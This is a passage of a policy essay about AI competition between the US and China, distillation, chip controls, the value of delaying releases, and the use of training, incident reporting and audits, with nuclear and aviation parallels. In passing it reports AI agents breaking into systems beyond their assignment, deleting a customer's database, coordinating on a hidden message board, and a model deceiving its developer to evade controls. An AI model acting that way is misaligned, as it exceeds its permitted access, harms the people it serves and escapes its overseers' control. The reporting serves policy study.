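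If the sceptics are right, cutting off distillation would add less than 6.5 months to the gap. The observed gap of about seven months doesn't show whether they are right, because it would look the same whether Chinese developers had caught up by copying or by working more efficiently.

### Signs that the restrictions work

The best recent evidence of delay comes from unnamed sources. Reuters reported in late November that the Chinese developer Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

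Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and a source estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot is unusually exposed to such a loss because it rents the machines it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers.

A six-month delay at Moonshot would not put China six months further behind, because another Chinese developer could take its place at the front. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that stopping distillation hurts independent developers more than those inside large technology companies, which have their own data from real users. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of distillation, so the large companies may depend on it more than the argument assumes.

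Product launches also slip for many reasons. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, the shortage has set Z.ai back less than the missed date suggests.

Chinese chips cannot yet replace American ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China, and expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes China's lag in chips to manufacturing limits and unreliable software, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western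 chips for at least the next few years.

In the longer term, the controls may encourage the industry they were supposed to hold back. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's processors. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap in capabilities was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was much less sure about what would happen after that.

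Enforcement makes a large difference to how many AI chips reach China. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. But Moonshot is now trying to rent more compute in Europe. Defences against copying also protect mainly the companies that adopt them. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began to distil Google's and Meta's as well, according to the Hong Kong news site etnet (2026), which relayed the Reuters report.

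Anthropic calls the chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's near-parity to talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, so it gains if the government closes the loopholes. RAND, which sells no competing models, also found a substantial slowdown, so the claim that controls have some effect doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

### Models that nobody can recall

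Restrictions affect the models that Chinese developers have yet to train, not the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The best of these at the end of November was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

For misuse, the lag between closed and open-weight models may matter more than the lag between countries. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail by four months on average, so a capability that an American company restricts today may soon be available to everybody. 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model as good as Mythos within months. If that model is open-weight, Anthropic's choice of careful customers will have delayed wider access only until its release.

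Copied models may also be less safe than the originals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. Slowing the copying would then have a safety benefit that isn't included in estimates of how many months rivals are delayed. But the people who deploy a copy would still need to know which safeguards are missing.

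### When the leader slows down as well

If Chinese developers learn from American releases, delaying those releases slows them too. If American companies trained models on the usual schedule but released each one six months later, Chinese developers would wait six months longer for answers to copy and for proof that a new technique works. ChinaTalk expects that this would roughly preserve the true gap between the two countries and might widen it, because the American companies would keep building in private.

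Slowing the training itself is riskier. A Chinese developer might make half a month's progress each month on its own and another half by learning from American models. If American developers halved their pace, it could continue at full speed while it still had American advances to copy. As it got closer, it would have less to copy, and its pace would fall towards the Americans' half speed, so it would come close but not overtake them. If it instead made a full month's progress each month on its own, it would close an eight-month lead in 16 months.

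A Chinese developer that could make three quarters of a month's progress each month without help would eventually overtake American companies that had slowed below that pace. So American companies can't stay ahead for good if they move more slowly than their rivals could unaided. Nobody knows how fast that is, for the same reason that nobody knows how much distillation contributes.

The dependence may also weaken, because a large developer is learning to do without the outputs of American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, as relayed by AI Under Heaven, he thinks that copying Claude can at best keep narrowing the gap and is unlikely to lead to overtaking it. The Information instead attributed the ban to ByteDance's wish to avoid angering the White House.

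This creates a conflict between two policies that people in Washington often recommend together. Successful defences against distillation would lengthen the American lead, perhaps by six months. But Chinese developers would then no longer learn from American models, so they wouldn't slow down when American companies held those models back. The United States would have a longer lead but would lose it faster once it slowed down.

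### What one American developer can do to another

American companies can all buy the same chips, but they can refuse to serve one another. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and it proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Cursor is the coding tool through which PocketOS lost its data. SpaceX, Cursor's new owner, develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

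Such a refusal deprives the rival of a product it could resell, and possibly of answers it could learn from. According to LawAI, Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI, which makes Grok, distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. But SpaceX would keep its own chips and researchers, and Cursor could still offer other companies' models. Cursor might lose customers without Grok being delayed by even a month.

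The restriction could leave those customers knowing less about the AI they deploy, at least for a while. A software company that has spent a year learning where an OpenAI model tends to fail would have to start again with a different one.

### How many months, and against whom

IFP estimates that stopping distillation completely would increase the lead over China from about seven months to about 13. If the rental rule also halved Chinese compute, the formula gives a lead of about 16 months. Both restrictions would have to work almost perfectly, and the defences against distillation have known gaps. The forecast of nine months is only two months longer than Epoch's average.

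A reasonable guess is that the measures of 2026 will add two to six months to the lead over Chinese developers during 2027. This is in addition to any effect of the earlier chip controls, which nobody has measured well. The lower end is more likely if BIS grants many licences or if Chinese developers can copy from the American companies with the weakest defences.

Restrictions on China give an American company no extra time against its American rivals. They may speed up competition within the US, since 80,000 Hours expects mostly American customers to buy the compute that Chinese companies can't have. OpenAI would then face better-equipped competitors in Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, all of which are ahead of every Chinese company.

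## Does delay make deployers less ignorant?

The 2026 restrictions may extend American developers' lead over their Chinese rivals by two to six months. Even if a developer uses all of that time to hold back a new model, deployers will know more only if somebody learns something in the meantime and tells them. They may also need to know things that nobody can learn while the model stays in the laboratory.

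### What people can learn before release

With more time before release, a developer can better measure what a model can do, try to provoke it into misbehaving and study how it works inside. Delay helps customers less. A hospital can train its staff on an older model and write rules for checking advice, but it cannot learn where the new model goes wrong until it gets access. Other gaps in knowledge don't depend on release dates. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, could have found out where Railway kept his backups at any time.

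Rare faults are hard to find before release because they take many runs to appear. Anthropic found harmful behaviour in about one of every 23,500 test runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that rare, a tester would need about 70,000 runs, which a large developer can manage. For a fault that appears once in a million uses, the tester would need three million runs. A product with ten million uses a day would reach that number in about seven hours.

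Before releasing a model, a developer can study the mistakes people make with it. In the British experiment with medical scenarios, the models did well alone but badly when 1,298 volunteers used them. A developer could run the same kind of trial on an unreleased model. Some questions about a model's effects, however, can be answered only in a real market. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* gives the example of whether AI will replace workers.

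### Two models in which waiting teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes an economic case for going slowly. In its model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, which is greater if the technology has become more capable, and some of these sectors cannot switch back.

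Society learns about the risk of a disaster by watching whether one happens. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. As long as no disaster happens, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster it cannot escape. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and the others follow at an increasing pace as μ falls.

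In the paper's example, μ starts at 20 per cent, a coming disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path, and by the paper's formula no sector should switch in the first 18. If it improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

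With the same numbers, society learns almost nothing in six months: μ falls only from 20 to 19.6 per cent. After ten years it is still 13 per cent. Society learns much more from a short delay if harms appear quickly. If a coming disaster took one year on average to arrive instead of 20, six months without one would bring μ down to 13 per cent.

In this model, society finds out whether the technology is dangerous but never how to make it safer. It also learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman justify this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that people might learn more from early adoption, and leave that possibility to later research.

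Their remedy also differs from restricting competitors because it slows the firms that would otherwise do harm. Firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, so a government should tax use of the technology, or ban it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Chip controls on China, by contrast, leave American firms free to adopt as fast as before.

Unlike that economy, the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, has two rival states, so waiting can mean losing a race. Each state has some knowledge of a risky technology. There are three levels of knowledge, and in every period each state has a fixed chance of reaching the next one. A state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the top level the technology is perfectly safe, so both states could avoid disaster by waiting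 until they reach it.

Take two states that are level with each other and one step short of full safety. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning later. Let a disaster cost each state 1 and losing the race cost e, the enmity between them. Waiting then costs each state e/2 on average. Suppose one state instead tries the weaker version now. Let p be the chance that the attempt ends the race, by victory or by disaster, and d the chance of disaster alone. The state saves e/2 if it wins and loses a further 1 − e/2 if it causes a disaster, so it does at least as well by waiting as long as

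ep/2 ≤ d

With an enmity of 0.5 and a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, both states wait only if an attempt carries at least a 5 per cent risk of disaster. Below that, the risk is too small to make them wait, although the technology is still dangerous.

Learning can therefore lead states to deploy a technology sooner, while it is still dangerous. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version available carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, neither state uses the technology until the laggard catches up or somebody reaches full safety. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use it immediately. A discovery that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would stop waiting.

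The same model gives a reason to doubt that a lead always provides more time. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes a risk on a technology it does not yet understand. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A leader can wait if it is so far ahead that its rival gives up, but two to six extra months are unlikely to make China give up.

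### Risk from use and risk from change

Much of the ignorance behind the accidents of 2026 concerned systems that people were already running. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) separates two kinds of risk that respond differently to delay. *State risk* comes from having a technology and lasts as long as people have it, while *transition risk* comes from developing and introducing a new one. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transition risk" for what Bostrom had called "step risk".

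Trammell and Aschenbrenner write about catastrophes that would end civilisation, but their arithmetic also applies to smaller disasters. If δ(t) is the hazard at time t, the cumulative risk X is the area under the curve of δ(t), and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−X).

When all the risk is state risk, each level of technology has its own hazard, and slower progress means spending longer at each level. Three years at a hazard of 5 per cent a year add 0.15 to X, while two years add 0.10. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress makes it safe sooner. Transition risk is more like a series of experiments, each of which may go wrong. Postponing an experiment doesn't reduce its risk, as cancelling it would, unless experiments are more dangerous when several happen at once.

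A pause on new models postpones transitions but doesn't change the state risk. An AI agent with access to a company's live database is as dangerous in the third month of a pause as it was the day before the pause began. If the owner misunderstands how the backups work, the pause won't fix that misunderstanding. It may even prolong the danger if the next model would have made fewer mistakes with databases.

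Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from their models that people who care about long-term survival should often welcome faster technological progress. But they also give an example in which this is wrong. In their example, safety measures improve with time regardless of technological progress, so faster progress brings dangerous abilities sooner but not the safety measures. Catastrophe then becomes certain, whereas people might have survived slower progress.

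Anyone who wants a pause to learn is relying on something like this example. A pause helps if understanding improves with time, but an early pause wastes time if understanding improves mainly with the technology, because researchers need strong models to study. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have wasted time for this reason, but that a pause now would help. These views are consistent if current models are strong enough that studying them helps researchers understand later ones, which is hard to know in advance.

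The general conclusion in favour of speed also supports speeding up AI less than it seems to. It is about accelerating all technology together, including defences, and the paper explicitly does not argue against regulating risky technologies. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more cautiously that once a risky technology exists, halting progress is not safe, so the rate of progress with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

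### What six months would be worth

Suppose a new AI system starts with a hazard of 4 per cent a month. The hazard falls continuously as people learn, halving every 12 months, and people use the system for 24 months. The cumulative risk is

X = 0.04 × (12 / ln 2) × (1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.519

and the chance of a disaster is 1 − e^(−0.519), or 40.5 per cent. The table compares this with several ways of delaying the launch, and with training the people who will use the system.

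| Policy | Monthly hazard at launch | Chance of disaster in 24 months of use |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4% | 40.5% |
| Six-month delay, people learn as fast as they would in use | 2.8% | 30.7% |
| Six-month delay, people learn half as fast | 3.4% | 35.4% |
| Six-month delay, nobody learns | 4% | 40.5%, six months later |
| No delay, training halves the starting hazard | 2% | 22.9% |

A delay would match the training only if it lasted a full year and people learned as fast during it as they would by using AI. Real training programmes may achieve much less than this one. But giving people time can have very different results from giving them knowledge, and a delay helps only through what people learn during it.

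An idle delay does reduce the risk if something better will replace the system on a fixed date. People then use the system for 18 months instead of 24, and the chance of disaster falls to 36 per cent. They also lose six months of whatever good the system does.

The table leaves out what people use while they wait. If the new system would have replaced an older one, a delay means they use the older one for six more months. If the older system's hazard is 1 per cent a month, this raises the 30.7 per cent to 34.8 per cent. Above about 2.5 per cent a month, the delay does more harm than good even if everyone learns at full speed during it.

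### The case for learning through release

Most of the benefit in the table comes from what people learn without using the AI. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the conclusion can reverse if regulators learn about harms only from real adoption. Waiting then postpones the benefits and nobody learns anything from it, while faster adoption reveals harms sooner, so people can respond. The case for speed is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, goes further and finds no reason to delay when people can assess harms only in the real world.

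Supporters of gradual release can also argue that early mistakes do limited damage, because the models are weak and have few users, and that developers can correct the faults before stronger models repeat them. Customers also try things that no tester would think of. Courts, insurers and security teams get actual cases to work on, which may prepare them better than predictions would. On this view, if a developer keeps its models secret for a year and then releases a perfected one, everyone else has missed a year of this experience.

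*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) proposes small-scale experiments, rather than a pause or an unrestricted release, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. In the example above, suppose the developer first releases the system to a tenth of its customers for six months, with a tenth of the usual hazard, and then to everyone for 24 months. The chance of disaster is 32 per cent if people learn as much from the limited release as they would from a full one, and 37 per cent if they learn half as fast. Both figures are lower than the 40.5 per cent that results if the system sits unused for six months and nobody learns.

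A regulator could require such a trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that the regulator first choose between releasing a system immediately and testing it in a *sandbox*, a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that a tax on expected harm falls short of the best outcome, because developers have different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. An ignorant developer may be too optimistic, so the sandbox test suits the problem well, and it works on any developer, with or without rivals.

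The main objection to learning through release is that some failures allow no second try. Reed, summarising an interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that developers who try to make a model more capable and produce a weak one will notice and try again, whereas a serious enough failure to make a model behave as intended may be irreversible. A small trial doesn't help much if a single copy of the model could cause the disaster, because having fewer users doesn't reduce the hazard proportionately. Publishing an open-weight model is never a small trial, since nobody can recall the copies.

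Using a system also produces evidence that people may never read, such as Anthropic's April test records. If nobody had learned anything from using the system in the earlier example, its hazard would have stayed at 4 per cent a month, and the chance of disaster over 24 months would have been 62 per cent. The argument for gradual release therefore depends on someone monitoring the system's use, just as the argument for delay depends on someone doing research in the meantime.

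The people harmed by a mistake may not be the ones who learn from it. Hugging Face and Services Australia, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiments. Gradual release is easier to defend when the early users have volunteered and any damage is limited to them.

### Does a delay store up a larger jump?

Opponents of pauses also worry that if developers keep buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they can train a much stronger model as soon as it ends. Deployers then face in one step the advances they would otherwise have met in several, with less chance to learn along the way.

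Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for transition risk makes this worry precise. In it, the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk of reaching a given level of technology. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard. Suppose, in that case, that developers normally take one step a year, at a hazard of 2 per cent. Two steps in two years add up to a risk of 4 per cent. If developers pause for a year and take both steps in the next, the risk is 8 per cent.

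Under the same assumption, a steady, slower pace reduces the total risk. At half speed, each step takes two years at a hazard of half a per cent a year, so two steps carry a total risk of only 2 per cent. Someone who thinks rapid change is dangerous therefore has a reason to support lasting limits on speed and to oppose a pause followed by rapid change.

The size of the jump depends on what developers stop doing. Holding back only the release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, leads to a bigger jump for customers if work on the next model continues. Delaying the training run leads to a smaller one, although chips and ideas still accumulate. Restricting a Chinese rival does not reduce the jump from an American developer's models.

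A good reply to the worry about jumps is that a pause on new models would give deployers time to master the old ones. The guest in Reed's summary says that companies are still far from fully adopting existing models, and calls the unused potential a "product overhang". The next model would be a larger step in capability, but the people receiving it would be better prepared. If they learn more in a year of practice than a year of progress would have added to what they need to learn, the pause narrows the gap between what systems can do and what their users understand.

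In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to accept a large build-up, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Safety researchers would spend the pause working on the system to be deployed instead of a weaker predecessor. A lead of only a few months would be most useful at that point, provided the developer recognised that it had reached AGI.

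He considers only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if they wait too long. A simplified calculation shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at launch is 20 per cent and halves with each year of safety work, while 1 per cent of people die each year who would have lived if the technology had come sooner and worked. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, which far outweighs the deaths, but the fifth lowers it by only about 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 per cent who die during that year. If a year's work reduced the risk only from 20 to 19.5 per cent, even the first year of waiting would not be worthwhile.

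So the answer here also depends on the rate of learning. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom's results vary with the assumed progress in safety, and that in some cases they favour launching at once even if the risk of catastrophe is 95 per cent. He also finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to consider only people alive today. Counting future generations would make a catastrophe far worse and a few years' delay much less important.

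### What developers learned during the delays of 2026

Actual delays have provided little evidence. The clearest failure is OpenAI's two-day pause in July, when the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' message board and spent the time on the wrong problem.

A longer delay did not eliminate ignorance either. Anthropic's April break-ins happened while the company was holding back Mythos, and no one there noticed them before the delay ended.

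Developers learned more once they had a specific failure to study. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how much its public safeguards help and became faster at detecting break-ins. But it kept running other systems for much of that time, so its pauses cannot explain all of this progress.

Anthropic's six-week training delay lasts until January, so it is too early to judge its effect. The company says it has fixed 18,000 security faults, but that figure measures work done, not how many faults remain or how much the hazard has fallen. In a better test, an outside evaluator would run the same tasks before and after the delay and count how often the model attacks systems outside its assignment. The evaluator could also ask customers' staff, before and after, to predict where the model will fail.

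## What does improving deployers' knowledge and judgement achieve?

A government can make deployers better informed without first gaining a longer lead over China. It can require companies to train their staff, make developers report accidents, or send outsiders to inspect their work. In the earlier calculation, training did more good than a six-month delay, but that calculation assumed the training would halve the hazard. Real programmes have a mixed record, so their benefits should be doubted as much as those of restriction.

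The available measures reach different people and fill different gaps in their knowledge. The table shows the most that each measure could plausibly achieve, judging by how it works.

| Measure | Who learns | What they may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training and licences | Staff who run the system | How it is set up, how large the risk is |
| Documentation from developers | Customers | What the model can do, how it is set up |
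| Incident reporting | Other developers and deployers | How large the risk is, which gaps they have overlooked |
| Annual audits | Managers and regulators | Whether the set-up follows the company's own rules |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, and readers of their reports | All four kinds of missing knowledge, but mostly about the developer's own work |

### Courses, warnings and interfaces

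The simplest remedy is to tell people that AI makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly gave some final-year high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. The students adopted 52 per cent of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce that share, but it did lead students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

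Reading a text is weak training, but planted errors still misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who had taken a whole course in using AI. That trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested ways of changing a model's advice rather than its users. They had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate numbers from pictures, first alone and then with the model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw the uncertain parts of the answer highlighted, and some got the reasoning without the final answer. These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly trusting or rejecting the model.

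Users seem to judge a model's answers better when they have something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Whether a warning is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. Let q be the share of its advice that is correct, a the fall in people's acceptance of wrong advice, and b the fall in their acceptance of correct advice. If people who reject the advice get the answer right when the AI was wrong, and wrong when it was right, a warning improves accuracy only if

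(1 − q)a > qb

When advice is right 90 per cent of the time, a warning helps overall only if it lowers acceptance of bad advice by more than nine times as many percentage points as it lowers acceptance of good advice. A warning that lowers acceptance of bad advice by 18 points and acceptance of good advice by 2 points has no overall benefit.

The result is very different if following bad advice does 20 times as much damage as ignoring good advice. The same warning is then worthwhile as long as acceptance of good advice falls by less than 40 points. General suspicion of AI is therefore useful before an agent deletes a database, though it is a poor habit for routine questions. A system that requires confirmation only before irreversible steps gets most of the benefit with few drawbacks.

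### Europe's duty to train staff

The European Union made training staff in AI a general legal duty and then softened it. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require companies that supply or deploy AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

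The change took effect on 27 July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new duty an obligation of means, so a company has to make an effort but does not have to show a result. The measures must still suit the employees' experience and the setting in which they use the system. A company that doesn't take the duty seriously can hand out a text like the one the students read, while a hospital that does has to find out who uses which tools and for what, and may learn about its own set-up in the process.

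A duty to achieve results would require a way to test for them. An employer could plant errors in an AI's advice, as the researchers did with the doctors, and count how many its staff caught before and after a course. The Act does not require such tests, but it directs the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could include them.

The duty may also not cover the operators behind the worst incidents of 2026. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant their tests to run in isolation, so Article 4 might not have applied to the people running them even in Europe.

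A licence is stricter, because nobody may operate the system without passing a test. Licensing every chatbot user would be absurd, but it would be manageable to license the few people who run models without safeguards or give agents administrator access to live systems. The nuclear industry has licensed operators for decades, though licensed operators were running the plant during its worst American accident.

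### What nuclear operators had not learned

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. The reactor was losing water, but they thought it had too much and cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

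The Kemeny Commission (1979), which President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, found the operators' training greatly deficient because it prepared them for normal running and small faults but hardly for serious accidents. Yet the training programme met the regulator's standards, and the plant's candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations, which tested the wrong knowledge.

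Others in the industry had the knowledge that the operators at Three Mile Island needed. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company did not pass on clear instructions to the plants that needed them.

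The electricity companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant, and presents its ratings to the chief executives. It circulates reports of faults throughout the industry and accredits training programmes. Crews also began to practise handling accidents regularly on simulators.

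American reactors then became much more reliable. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Output measures safety only indirectly, but a plant whose staff keep making mistakes rarely runs for long without interruption.

It is impossible to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every plant operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules at the same time. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, attribute part of the later improvement to market reform. When states opened their electricity markets to competition and many plants changed owners, the output of those plants rose by about 10 per cent relative to the others. Hausman (2014), in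 *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety had suffered. Competition and safety can apparently coexist under a strict regulator.

INPO also needed that regulator. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

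### What pilots knew but did not say

In aviation, someone in the cockpit often knew about the danger but didn't change the captain's mind. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to the low fuel or to his crew's remarks about it, and that the rest of the crew had not made their concern clear enough. OpenAI had a comparable problem in July 2026, when its leaders lacked facts that another team in the company knew.

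*Crew resource management* grew out of accidents like this. It teaches junior crew members to state concerns plainly and captains to ask for them. Whole crews practise together in simulators. United began such a programme in 1981, and other airlines followed.

*Team Training in the Skies* (Salas et al., 2001) reviewed 58 studies of the training. Participants generally liked it, their attitudes improved, and crews often behaved better in simulated flights. The reviewers could not establish whether the training had made flying safer. Accident rates have fallen a great deal since the 1970s, but aircraft, engines and collision warnings have also improved.

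Accidents are too rare for researchers to show whether the training prevents them. If one flight in a million has a serious accident and the training halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 46 million flights with trained crews and as many with untrained crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No airline would leave its crews untrained for such a study.

AI is easier to study in this respect. At the rate of harmful behaviour that Anthropic found in its own test runs, a similar comparison would take about a million runs in each group, which a large developer can manage. The developer could randomly assign its operators to use a new checklist or not, then count the break-ins in a simulated network. It would actually need more runs than that, because one careless operator may repeat the same mistake many times.

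In other ways, the comparison makes AI training look more effective than it is. A reactor runs for decades on physics that engineers understand, and pilots fly the same type of aircraft for years. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, seven weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. At that pace, a course that takes six months to write and teach will be three models out of date by the time staff finish it. Courses can still teach habits that stay useful when models change, such as limiting an agent's permissions and keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them.

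No one has a complete list of an AI model's faults to put into a simulator. No course could have told OpenAI's operators that many of their agents' tasks were impossible, because even the people who wrote the tasks did not know. The electricity companies in 1979 were mostly local monopolies, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers.

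### Reporting accidents to people who could repeat them

Airlines came to share safety information even though they compete. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Some weeks before, a United crew had nearly crashed in the same way on the same approach, and United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry, which gives people who report their own mistakes some protection against penalties.

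A report of this kind can help even other companies that don't know they are missing something, because it shows them where to look. OpenAI's disclosure in July did this for Anthropic.

American states now have rules on reporting, but they cover much less. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so they never start for a developer that never looks at its records.

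The definition of an incident matters even more. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed act, lists four kinds. Three involve death, injury or a disaster that harms more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so lawyers could argue that most of them fell outside the definition.

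Under the same text, reports go to a state agency and the attorney general and are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agency would publish an anonymised annual summary from 2029. This protects companies' secrets, but a rival whose system has the same fault might wait a year to learn anything about it. The European rules are also narrow. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, suppliers of high-risk systems under the exclusive authority of the EU's AI Office must report serious incidents directly to that office. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, which leaves out many ordinary business agents.

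Documentation reaches customers sooner. The Illinois text requires every frontier developer to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions when it releases the model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Customers could learn from these documents what a model can do, but Crane would not have learned how Railway stored his backups, because a model's developer does not know every system that customers will connect to it.

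### Audits that check a developer against its own rules

Most transparency laws rely on developers to report on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. From January 2028, a developer that has more than $500 million in annual revenue and uses more than a set amount of computing power to train models must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

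The auditor checks whether the developer's internal controls work and whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. In the engrossed text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can forbid it from taking notes or removing documents.

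Such an audit is well suited to addressing ignorance of how a system is set up. If a company requires staff to verify that a test network is isolated, an auditor can ask for proof that they did. The audit is less suited to finding out what a new model can do, since a company can follow every rule in a framework that omits the main danger.

A yearly audit also comes too late for many faults. Anthropic's April break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. An audit on a random day of the year would have had a one in four chance of falling within those months, and the auditor would still have had to read the test records to find them. The prospect of an audit may help more than the audit itself if it makes staff check the network beforehand.

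### Evaluators inside the laboratory

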